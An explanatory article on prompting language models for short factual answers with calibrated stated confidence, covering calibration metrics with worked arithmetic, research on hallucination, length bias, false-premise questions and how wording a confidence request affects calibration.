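# Prompting language models for short factual answers with calibrated confidence

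## What stated confidence is and how calibration is measured

A language model's false answers often read as smoothly as its true ones, so readers can learn little from the wording about whether to believe an answer. One remedy is stated confidence (often called "verbalized confidence" in research papers), which is a probability, score or phrase that the model writes with a short answer to indicate how likely the answer is to be right. Stated confidence is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, answers given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

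An example shows why stated confidence is useful. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots in May 2025 for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms and placed the dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and placed it at Harvard in 2005, while Llama gave a third title and placed it at MIT in 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, and none of the replies expressed any doubt.

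Suppose ChatGPT had instead written only the title, followed by "20%". The title would still be wrong, but the user would know to look it up before citing it. With fifty such questions, the user could sort the answers by confidence, check the doubtful ones, and estimate how many errors remain in the rest. Twenty unchecked answers at 90%, for example, would contain about two errors. Anyone who keeps a record can also test whether the 90% answers are right nine times in ten, whereas a confident paragraph gives no success rate to test. The percentages are useful only if they track accuracy, and a model can also write "95%" after an invented title.

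### Where confidence can be read

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step. The first stage of training produces a base model by teaching it to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant using example replies and reinforcement learning, which rewards the kinds of replies that people or automatic graders prefer.

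The first stage of training gives some reason to expect calibrated probabilities. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) imagine a base model that puts 70% of its probability on its favoured answer over a set of questions but is right on only 60% of them. Shifting some probability to other answers would lower the model's prediction error, and training that minimises this error should make such an easy improvement. They proved part of this argument and supported the rest with experiments. Post-training is designed for other goals, and in the same experiments it systematically broke the calibration.

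Confidence can be read in three places. One is the model's own statement, the percentage it writes. Another is the token probabilities of its answer. On a multiple-choice question this is simple, because the answer is a single letter with a single probability. A free answer has several tokens, and a common recipe, which *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) sets out, takes their geometric mean:

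confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Token probabilities are an imperfect measure of confidence in a claim because they are probabilities of wordings. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" make the same claim but split the probability between them, so a low value may mean only that the claim can be phrased in many ways. Users also cannot see the token probabilities of most deployed models.

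Finally, confidence can be read from agreement among repeated samples. The user asks the same question several times, with random sampling on, and takes the share of replies that give the most common answer. For example, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with an instruction to reply only if it knew, and got 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. No date came up twice, so agreement is one in three, the lowest possible with three samples. All three dates were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Someone has to decide which replies count as the same answer, which Nakkiran and colleagues had a second language model do, and ten samples cost about ten times as much as one.

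Stated confidence is appealing because it requires neither special access to the model nor repeated runs, but it is less clear what the number reflects. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) investigated this in Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internals can be inspected. They copied the model's internal activity from the position just after a low-confidence answer into the same position after a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed. They concluded that the model assesses the answer as it completes it, stores the assessment and retrieves it when prompted for a number. Token probabilities accounted for only part of that assessment.

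This makes the written number meaningful, but not necessarily the best estimate the model contains. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied three smaller open models. In one of them, a simple linear readout of the internal activity tracked how often the model answered a question correctly, with a correlation of 0.80. The pattern of activity associated with stated confidence was almost unrelated to the pattern associated with accuracy. A model can thus contain usable information about its own accuracy without using it in the confidence it states. Neither team examined the large commercial models that most people use.

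Studies disagree about which of the three sources works best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons, some favouring stated confidence, some token probabilities and some sample agreement. It also shows that which source performs best can depend on the method of comparison, even when the answers stay the same.

### Two papers from 2022

Two papers published within a few months of each other set the pattern for later work. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, to write a confidence level after its answers to arithmetic questions. They based the training labels on GPT-3's own accuracy. If the model got 40% of one kind of question right, they labelled every answer to that kind of question 40%. The method is crude, since it can give "10 × 10 = 100" a low label merely because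 GPT-3 was bad at multiplying two-digit numbers in general.

The model was trained on addition and subtraction, then tested on other kinds of questions. On questions with many right answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its stated confidence had a mean squared error of 0.220, compared with 0.374 for the answer's token probability and 0.341 for a fixed guess (lower is better). On multiplication and division, stated confidence scored 0.155, no better than the fixed guess at 0.153 and worse than token probability at 0.104. So a model could learn to put usable confidence into words, though this did not always beat the alternatives. In one version the model chose among five verbal levels, each of which took its meaning from the success rate that training attached to it. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better as labels than "lowest" to "highest".

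Later work in this line replaced the crude labels. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) sets a training target for each question based on how often sampled answers agree, so six matching answers out of ten give a target of 0.6.

The other paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), came from the AI company Anthropic and introduced P(True). The model first answers a question. A new prompt then shows it the question and the proposed answer, with two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability the model gives to option A. This avoids the problem of competing phrasings because the whole judgement rests on one token. P(True) is not stated confidence in the strict sense, since the model writes no percentage and the user must be able to read token probabilities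 to obtain one.

P(True) values were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50% without worked examples, but became reasonably calibrated with twenty examples in the prompt. On short-answer tasks, it also helped to show the model several of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them. The same team trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the predicted chance of a correct answer was 18%, and it rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question.

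Most of these results concern base models. In the models Kadavath and colleagues tested after reinforcement learning, the probabilities appeared badly miscalibrated, but a single adjustment that flattened them largely corrected this on three tests. P(True) is still in use, and *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) evaluates it alongside stated confidence and sample agreement.

### The measures, worked on one example

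Suppose a model answered 100 questions. It gave 60 of the answers with a stated confidence of 95%, and 48 of those were right. It gave the other 40 at 70%, and 26 of those were right. In all, 74 answers were right.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, wrote down the definition of perfect calibration that most later papers use:

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

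*Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) explains calibration with weather forecasts. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a number of days, it should rain on roughly 70% of them. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, because a single answer given at 70% confidence can be right or wrong without showing that 70% was a mistake. In the example, the 95% answers were right 80% of the time and the 70% answers 65% of the time, so the model was overconfident in both groups, by 15 percentage points in the first and 5 in the second.

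Overconfidence is the simplest summary of the miss:

overconfidence = average confidence − accuracy

Average confidence is (60 × 0.95 + 40 × 0.70) / 100 = 0.85, and accuracy is 0.74, so the model is overconfident by 11 percentage points. If accuracy were higher than average confidence, the model would be underconfident.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups of similar confidence, usually called bins, and averages the gaps. With n answers in all and n_b of them in bin b:

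ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in b − average confidence in b|

In this example, ECE is 0.6 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.65 − 0.70| = 0.09 + 0.02 = 0.11. It equals overconfidence here only because both groups err in the same direction. If 30 of the 40 answers at 70% had been right instead of 26, that group would be underconfident by 5 points. ECE would still be 0.11, but overconfidence would drop to 0.07 because the two errors partly cancel. ECE discards the direction of the error, so *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also reports overconfidence.

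ECE also depends on where the bins begin and end. In Pavlovic's worked example, nine predictions have an ECE of 0.104 with five bins. With ten bins, the same predictions have an ECE of about 0.18. Guo and colleagues used bins of equal width, Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions, and Michael and colleagues used ten equal intervals plus an eleventh bin for answers at exactly 100%. Two published ECE figures are comparable only if the binning is the same. Even so, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a textbook-style introduction, describes ECE as the measure that scientific publications usually report.

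The Brier score needs no bins. Write cᵢ for the confidence of answer i, and yᵢ for the outcome, 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

A right answer at 95% has a squared error of 0.05² = 0.0025, and a wrong one has 0.95² = 0.9025. At 70%, the squared errors are 0.09 for a right answer and 0.49 for a wrong one. The total is 48 × 0.0025 + 12 × 0.9025 + 26 × 0.09 + 14 × 0.49 = 20.15, and dividing by the 100 answers gives 0.2015, or about 0.20. The twelve wrong answers at 95% account for more than half of the total.

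Squaring the error rewards the model for stating its confidence accurately. If an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model writes c, the expected penalty is q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c². This is smallest when c equals q, so overstating and understating confidence both increase it. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.27 if the model writes 95% and 0.21 if it writes 70%. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule.

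AUROC measures discrimination, that is, how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. (The letters stand for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve from signal detection.) Draw one right answer and one wrong answer at random:

AUROC = P(the right one has higher confidence) + ½ P(the two are equal)

The example contains 74 × 26 = 1,924 such pairs. In 48 × 14 = 672 of them, the right answer has 95% confidence and the wrong one 70%. In another 48 × 12 + 26 × 14 = 940, the two have equal confidence. Counting each tie as half, AUROC is (672 + 470) / 1,924, or about 0.59, not far above the 0.5 expected by chance. Nearly half the pairs are ties because the model uses only two confidence levels. AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked, so it would be the same if the model had written 10% and 5% in place of 95% and 70%.

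### Why one measure is not enough

If the model gave the same 100 answers, 74 of them right, but stated 74% confidence in every one, all the answers would fall in one bin. That bin's accuracy would equal its confidence, so ECE would be zero. The Brier score would be 0.74 × 0.26² + 0.26 × 0.74² = 0.192, slightly better than before. AUROC would be exactly 0.5, because every right answer would tie with every wrong one. The constant therefore improves ECE and the Brier score, but it doesn't help the user decide which answer to check.

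*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes a decomposition of the Brier score that explains this result. It comes from the meteorological statistician Allan Murphy. The score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a credit for separating easy cases from hard ones, plus a term fixed by overall accuracy. For the original figures, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.05² = 0.0145, the credit is 0.6 × (0.80 − 0.74)² + 0.4 × (0.65 − 0.74)² = 0.0054, and the fixed term is 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924. Together they give the 0.2015 found above. For the constant, the penalty and the credit are both zero. It scores better because the original model's penalty for exaggeration is larger than its small credit for telling cases apart.

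That also points to what is worth keeping in the original model. Suppose the user reads each 95% as 80% and each 70% as 65%, the rates at which those answers were in fact right:

| Measure | Model's own figures (95%, 70%) | Always 74% | Corrected figures (80%, 65%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| ECE | 0.11 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.202 | 0.192 | 0.187 |
| AUROC | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

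The corrected figures have a better Brier score than the constant and discriminate as well as before. The gain would probably be smaller on new questions, since the correction comes from the same 100 answers. Relabelling cannot make the constant discriminate, because every answer has the same figure. Arithmetic can often correct poor calibration, but it cannot supply the information missing from figures that discriminate poorly. Accuracy is no substitute for measuring either property. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compares 15 models by Brier score, the most accurate model is not the best calibrated.

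Confidence scores can do well on all three measures even if they ignore the answer given. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and tested a confidence score based only on the question's difficulty. The score reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. A model with this kind of confidence would give "Sydney" and "Canberra" the same percentage when asked for the capital of Australia.

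## Asking for a short answer, and what brevity does to accuracy

A percentage is easiest to interpret when it follows a single claim. If a model writes three sentences about Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize and ends with "80%", the reader can't tell whether the figure refers to the date, the prize or the reason it was awarded. Prompts that ask for stated confidence therefore usually ask for a short answer first.

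"Be concise" is a vague way to ask, because the model has to guess what to leave out. It is better to name the form of the reply. Suppose the question is when Einstein won the Nobel Prize. The answer has a small complication, because the Nobel committee held back the 1921 physics prize for a year and gave it to him in 1922. Different instructions leave different amounts of room for that:

| Instruction | A reply that follows it | What the instruction permits |
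|---|---|---|
| "Reply with the year only." | 1922 | One claim and no qualification |
| "Reply in one sentence." | Einstein received the 1921 physics prize in 1922. | A qualification or correction, but also extra claims that may be wrong |
| "Give the answer first, then at most one reason." | 1922. The committee had held back the 1921 prize for a year. | An answer the reader can pick out at once, and one supporting claim to check |

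The year-only format is the easiest to grade automatically, but it works well only if the question has one acceptable answer. If 1921 and 1922 are both defensible but the answer key lists only 1921, the program would mark "1922" wrong, and the model would have had no room to explain the answer.

In the last format, the model writes the reason after the answer, so the reason cannot have helped it find the answer. Many models can still work through the question beforehand in a reasoning trace outside the visible reply, and a limit on the reply does not necessarily shorten that trace.

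### Why assistants write at length by default

An assistant given no instruction about length will often write a paragraph when asked for a date. This is partly a result of post-training. Developers show people two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. A second model, called a reward model, learns to predict these choices and then scores the assistant's replies during reinforcement learning. If the raters tend to prefer long replies, the reward model learns to score longer replies higher, and the assistant learns to write more.

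Studies reviewed in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) found that annotators in several collections of human preferences tended to pick the longer reply, and that training greatly amplified even a slight preference for length. Public rankings of models also changed substantially when researchers controlled for length in crowdsourced comparisons.

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that a standard reinforcement learning method doubled the average length of replies from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A modified method that discouraged padding left the average almost unchanged, at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score on the benchmark rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

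Raters may have good reason to prefer longer replies, which often contain more information, so *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on school maths questions, where padding can lengthen an answer without making it more correct. A reward model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, favoured the verbose answers, while some state-of-the-art reward models overcorrected and penalised them. Newer assistants may therefore differ in how much they write by default, and it helps to read a few of a model's ordinary replies before adding a length limit.

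### Questions with a false premise

The main evidence that asking for brevity can do harm comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed by the AI-testing company Giskard. *Phare* tested 17 models on 876 questions generated from satirical material in English, French and Spanish, including articles from *The Onion* and its French counterpart *Le Gorafi*. One question was which country planned to send elite units to secure French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. There was no such plan, but a model replied that Italy was ready to send Carabinieri units under a confidential agreement between President Macron and Giorgia Meloni.

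Each model received about half of the questions with a neutral prompt, such as "Your task is to answer questions asked by the user." For the other half, the prompt included an instruction to answer "in a concise manner", "in a few words", "briefly" or "in a short manner". None of these prompts covered what to do if a question made no sense. Three language models then judged every reply, and the majority decided whether it passed.

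Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse with the concise prompts, and the largest drop was about 20 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for resistance to hallucination fell from 84% to 64%, according to PC Gamer's *Turns out asking AI chatbots for answers in a specific way*. GPT-4o and all three Claude models in the test were also among the eleven. Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini and four others showed no significant change.

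These scores measure how often the model avoided going along with a made-up story, not how often its answer was correct. If the question itself was absurd, such as one about the first canine president of the United States, the judges passed any reply that did not play along. If the question was sensible and only the satirical answer was absurd (yoga as the country's second most common cause of death, for instance), they passed any reply that did not repeat that answer, even if it named another wrong cause. The fall from 84% to 64% therefore shows that the model went along with more made-up stories. Phare also contains 679 factual questions based on news reports and Wikipedia, but the brevity effect that Le Jeune and colleagues report concerns the satirical ones.

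Asking for a short answer can make a model less accurate when the question contains a false premise. A good reply to "Briefly tell me why Japan won WWII" has to reject the question, because Japan lost. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, argues that effective rebuttals generally need longer explanations. A model that has to be brief must then either invent a short answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question.

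Lack of space cannot be the whole explanation, because a few words are enough to reject a false premise, though not to explain where it came from. "Japan lost the war" is four words long. So is "Leopards don't have wings", which *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives as a suitable response to a question about whether winged leopards fly faster than birds.

The worry about seeming unhelpful is a more plausible explanation. If a prompt asks for "a few words" and the question begins "Which country", the obvious way to comply is to name a country. Longer replies may also simply give a model more chances to add a caveat, which may be enough for the judges to pass them. Phare's comparison cannot separate these explanations, but adding a concise prompt that explicitly allows the model to reject the question could.

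The Japan example is probably too easy to mislead today's models. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that recent models handle plain false premises easily and that testing them requires subtler ones. The question about French institutions is a more realistic risk because it sounds like news and asks for an ordinary kind of fact. A one-word reply, "Italy", would also omit the odd details that might make a reader suspicious of a longer answer. Adding a confidence percentage would help only if the model lowered it because of the false premise.

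The models in that test are now old. In December 2025 Giskard released a second version of the benchmark that added newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet (Berenstein, 2025, *Phare LLM benchmark V2*). None of the newest flagship models was significantly more factual than its predecessor of 18 months earlier. Reasoning models were better at debunking false claims that a user stated openly, but had no statistical advantage when the falsehood was a subtle assumption in the question.

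Berenstein's account is not entirely consistent, because it describes more capable models as safer on misinformation but also reports almost no link between misinformation resistance and a model's rating on LM Arena, a site where users vote between replies. The weakness that brevity exposed was still present in late 2025, but the account gives no new comparison of concise and neutral prompts, so Phare does not show whether asking for brevity still makes that weakness worse.

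### Well-formed questions

Dora's explanation does not apply to a question such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which has no false premise to correct and can be answered fully in one word. A short reply could still lower accuracy on such questions if the model needed the extra text to reach the answer, or raise it if the extra text would have led the model to a wrong answer.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found evidence of both effects. He first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models did better than large ones, by 28.4 percentage points on average. The small models had up to 10 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the large ones had more than 70 billion. Hakim suspected that the large models would have answered more of these problems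 correctly if they had written less.

To test this, he gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models with three kinds of prompt. The control prompt set no limit on length. The brief prompt allowed fewer than 50 words for maths problems and 10 words for reading comprehension. The direct prompt asked for the final answer with no reasoning.

With the control prompt, the small models were right 84.4% of the time and the large ones 40.2%. The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points, to 66.5%, and lowered the small models' by 3.1 points. It also cut the large models' median reply from 197 tokens to 78. The direct prompt cut it to 57 tokens and narrowed the accuracy gap between the two groups further, from 14.8 points to 7.8, but Hakim reports that accuracy declined in both groups. He takes this as a sign that some reasoning is useful.

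The effect of the brief prompt varied by benchmark. The table shows by how many points the small models led, with a negative figure where the large models came out ahead:

| Benchmark | Problems | Lead with control prompt | Lead with brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| MMLU-STEM (scientific knowledge) | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
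| BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

The reversals that give the paper its title come from two benchmarks with a total of 24 problems. Brevity did not help on BoolQ. Hakim suggests that longer replies were useful there because a model has to connect several sentences of the passage to answer the questions.

A more serious problem is that he chose the 115 problems on which large models had done unusually badly. Some of those failures would have been accidents of wording. Hakim also set the models to pick the most likely token at every step, so repeating a prompt would repeat the failure, while almost any change to the prompt would give the model another chance to answer correctly. Large models would then tend to improve on these problems whatever the change was, and small models, which had done unusually well, would tend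 to get worse. This effect, called regression to the mean, could even produce the reversals, because large models normally beat small ones on such benchmarks. Testing another prompt with an irrelevant change of wording would have shown how much of the gain had nothing to do with brevity.

Regression to the mean is unlikely to explain the whole effect, since it should have narrowed the gap on BoolQ too. But the 26-point gain is a poor estimate of what a user would see. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound, partly because he favoured large models that showed the problem strongly. Two of the four models, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are also below his cut-off for a large model. Even if the gain is real, 26.3 points on 7.7% of the problems would add only about two points to accuracy on the whole set, assuming that brevity changed nothing on the other 1,370 problems, which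 he did not test.

Hakim's results do not contradict Phare's, because a model passes Phare's absurd questions by rejecting the premise and Hakim's problems by giving the answer in the key. His results suggest that a limit of a few dozen words is safer than a demand for the bare answer when the question requires reasoning and the model can only reason in its reply. If the model only has to recall a fact, neither study gives much reason to expect a short reply to be less accurate than a long one.

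### Errors in longer answers

A longer factual answer makes more claims, so it will usually contain more false ones. It is less obvious whether the share of false claims also rises. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They changed only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500. They split each reply into single facts and had a language model check each one against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia did not support it.

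In the biographies, 94.5% of the claims were true at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. In the descriptions of other subjects, the share fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%. These figures are averages over the whole text, so the later claims in a long text may be less accurate than the average. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, and the first 100 words of a 500-word biography are as reliable as a 100-word biography, then about 10.5% of the claims in the remaining 400 words are false, compared with 5.5% in the first 100.

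Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations for the decline. Their results supported the explanation that the model runs out of facts it can reliably recall, since accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between several. Early mistakes did not appear to cause later ones. When the researchers planted an error in the first sentence of each biography, for example by changing Harrison Ford's date of birth from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, the later sentences were no less accurate (91.2% of their claims were true, against 90.8% without the planted error). Newly written passages were also equally accurate however much text came before them, which counts against the explanation that models become less accurate when they have more text to take into account.

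Some of the decline may come from marking errors. The automatic checker agreed with human annotators on 89% of a sample of 786 facts, so its error rate is larger than the four-point fall in the biographies. If longer biographies contain more obscure facts, the checker may mark more true facts as wrong, because obscure facts are harder to find on Wikipedia or Google. The experiment also tested only GPT-4o, which newer models have long surpassed.

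The finding gives limited support for short answers. In a biography, a short limit lets the model include only the facts it is most likely to get right. A question about someone's date of birth specifies the fact, so the model cannot swap it for an easier one. Asking for the date alone avoids false claims about the person's schooling or marriage, but there is no reason to think it makes the date itself more likely to be right.

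### A prompt that leaves room for a correction

The concise prompts in Phare asked for brevity and gave no alternative. A better prompt makes an exception for questions that have no correct answer because they assume something false:

> Answer with a name, date or number and nothing else. If the question assumes something that is false or never happened, do not answer it as asked. Write "False premise:" and correct the mistake in one sentence.

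With this prompt, the reply to the Japan question could be "False premise: Japan lost the Second World War." The fixed opening also lets a program separate corrections from ordinary answers. "I don't know" is suitable in a different case, when the question has an answer but the model lacks it.

Neither Phare nor Hakim tested a prompt of this kind, so anyone who adopts it should try it on a mixture of sound and unsound questions. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) shows why both are necessary. It examines a language model that runs on the user's own device. The model wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions, but it made up answers to 69.1% of 110 questions with a false premise, 42.7 points more than a comparable Gemma model. The new instruction could also make a model object to sound questions. *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026)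 reports that weak checking of premises makes models worse at answering questions in general.

The user can also remove the assumption from the question. "Did any country plan to send units to France, and if so, which?" is safer than "Which country planned to send units to France?" because it makes "no" an ordinary answer. Avoiding a certain tone also helps. In a separate test, Le Jeune and colleagues presented false claims to the same 17 models in different tones, from "Could it be true that…" to "I firmly believe that…". Ten of the models were significantly sensitive to tone, and more confident wording reduced their success at debunking by up to 15%.

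Short answers suit questions with one settled answer that fits in a few words, such as the capital of a country, the author of a novel or the boiling point of a substance. They also suit calculations if the model can do its working elsewhere. They are less suitable for questions about a supplied passage when the answer depends on several sentences, as Hakim's results for BoolQ suggest, and a limit of one sentence is then better than a limit of one word. One sentence is also a better limit when the answer depends on how a term is defined. Paris, for example, has about two million people in the city proper and several times that in the metropolitan area, so the reply needs room to say which figure it gives. Questions that begin with "why" usually need more than a sentence, because the answer may have several parts and because the question assumes that the thing happened.

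## Wording the request for a confidence figure

The way a prompt asks for confidence can greatly affect how well calibrated the model's figures are. In 2023, GPT-3.5 had an expected calibration error of 0.34 on a set of science exam questions when the prompt asked for an answer and then, in a second message, for the probability that it was right. The error was 0.065 when the prompt asked for four possible answers at once, each with its own probability.

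Those results come from *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023), one of the first two systematic comparisons of such prompts. It tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 on 1,000 trivia questions (TriviaQA), 1,000 science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). A month later, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) compared five prompts on tasks ranging from school arithmetic to professional law. When simply asked for a confidence figure, the models mostly gave figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. No prompt was best for every model and task.

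The models in both papers are long out of date, but anyone writing such a prompt today faces the same choices. Later papers have mostly examined these choices one at a time.

### In the same reply or in a second message

The simplest request puts the answer and the figure in one reply:

> Answer the question in as few words as possible. On the next line, give the probability that your answer is correct, from 0% to 100%. Write nothing else.

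The alternative is to ask for the answer alone and follow it with a second message:

> What is the probability that your answer is correct? Reply with a percentage only.

Tian and colleagues tried both with GPT-3.5. The table gives the expected calibration error (lower is better):

| Prompt | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, figure in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
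| One answer, figure in a second message | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four answers, figures in the same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Four answers, figures in a second message | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
| One answer with a phrase, such as "likely" | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

With one answer, the second message made calibration worse on all three sets. This result comes from one old model, but the second message also requires another call, so the single reply is the sensible starting point.

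Xiong and colleagues had more success when they made the second request in a fresh chat, where they gave the question and the answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. For GPT-4, this gave the most consistent improvement over the plain prompt. The prompt in the fresh chat also asked for some brief reasoning, so the two experiments differ in more than one way. Nothing in a fresh chat marks the answer as the model's own, a difference that turned out to matter in later work.

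A user who wants a figure with every reply can store the request as a standing instruction. The forum post *Tip* suggests one for ChatGPT's settings, which asks it to end each reply with "Confidence: X%" and to explain briefly if the figure is below 80%. In the sample conversation, ChatGPT answers three questions about its own calibration and writes that it is about 90% confident each time. Three replies are too few to judge the method, but the constant 90% is no help in choosing what to check, and each time it covers several claims at once. A narrower instruction avoids the second problem:

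> When I ask a question that has a short factual answer, give the answer first and then "Confidence: X%" for that answer alone. Leave the figure out of other replies.

### One guess or several

The four-answer prompt did best in the table, or close to it, on every set of questions. A version for everyday use might read:

> Give your four best guesses, each as short as possible, with the probability that each one is correct. List the most likely first. The probabilities may add up to less than 100%.

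The user then takes only the guess with the highest probability. The prompt adds a last sentence to the version Tian and colleagues used, to allow for the possibility that the right answer is not on the list.

Asking a model for several guesses, each with a probability, draws on a finding from psychology that people become less overconfident when they have to consider why they might be wrong. A model that gives only one birth year has no alternatives to compare it with, but if it has to give four, assigning 95% to the first leaves only 5% for the other three. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one cut its calibration error from 0.201 to 0.056 on SciQ and from 0.350 to 0.198 on TruthfulQA. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated, the error rose from 0.024 to 0.041.

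Most of this gain seems to come from lower figures overall rather than from better recognition of wrong answers. Tian and colleagues also rescaled each set of figures with one fitted number, which corrects general overconfidence. After that correction, GPT-4's Brier score on SciQ was 0.165 with one guess and 0.185 with four, so the single guess was slightly better. Asking for extra guesses may therefore help little when labelled questions are available to correct the figures. Without such questions, it provides a rough correction but makes the reply longer.

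Asking a model to list rival answers can also fail to correct its overconfidence. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (Wang and Stengel-Eskin, 2025) tested a version with ten guesses on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. Both models still put far too much probability on their top answer, with a calibration error of 0.338 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

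### A number or a phrase

People often express doubt in words, and a prompt can ask a model to do the same:

> Give the shortest answer you can. Then choose the phrase that best describes how likely it is to be right: almost certain, likely, about even, unlikely, almost no chance.

Measuring the calibration of phrases requires assigning each one a probability. Tian and colleagues first used the values that 123 people gave such phrases in a social media survey. With those values, GPT-3.5 was better calibrated using phrases than a single percentage on all three sets. GPT-4 was better calibrated with phrases on SciQ and TruthfulQA but worse on TriviaQA, and Claude 2 was worse on all three. Llama 2 was much better with phrases on SciQ (0.071 against 0.196) and much worse on TriviaQA (0.179 against 0.071).

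The researchers then replaced the survey values with the model's own success rate for each phrase, measured on a separate set of questions. GPT-4's error on SciQ fell to 0.028. Most of this improvement came from using the success rates rather than from the phrases themselves, and percentages can benefit from the same kind of correction. After rescaling, GPT-4's single percentages had an error of 0.084 on SciQ.

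A number is usually better than a phrase because it can be interpreted without a survey, and a program can sort answers by it. If the final reader would prefer words, software can convert the number into a phrase afterwards, using the same cut-offs every time.

### The scale

Almost every prompt of this kind uses percentages or a scale from 0 to 100. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked whether that is a good choice. They tested six main models on 3,136 questions. Of these, 1,000 came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, and the rest came from TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

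On the 0–100 scale, each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible values, and its three most frequent values made up between 78% and 92% of its reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of the questions and answered 79% of those correctly.

Confidence figures were more spread out when the prompt asked for them on a 0–20 scale. For GPT-5.2 on MMLU, their entropy (a measure of how evenly they spread over the possible values) rose from 1.48 bits to 2.85. This is a little surprising, because each step on that scale is worth five percentage points, and models already tend to give multiples of five. Dai and Wang suggest that numbers such as 90, 95 and 100 are so common in training text that they act as default outputs. Those numbers are not available on a 0–20 scale.

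Spreading the figures out is only useful if they then separate right answers from wrong ones. To measure that, Dai and Wang use metacognitive efficiency, a ratio from signal detection theory. It starts with a cut-off, such as 90% of the scale, and counts every figure above it as high confidence. Let H be the share of right answers with high confidence, and F the share of wrong answers with high confidence. Then:

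meta-d′ = z(H) − z(F)
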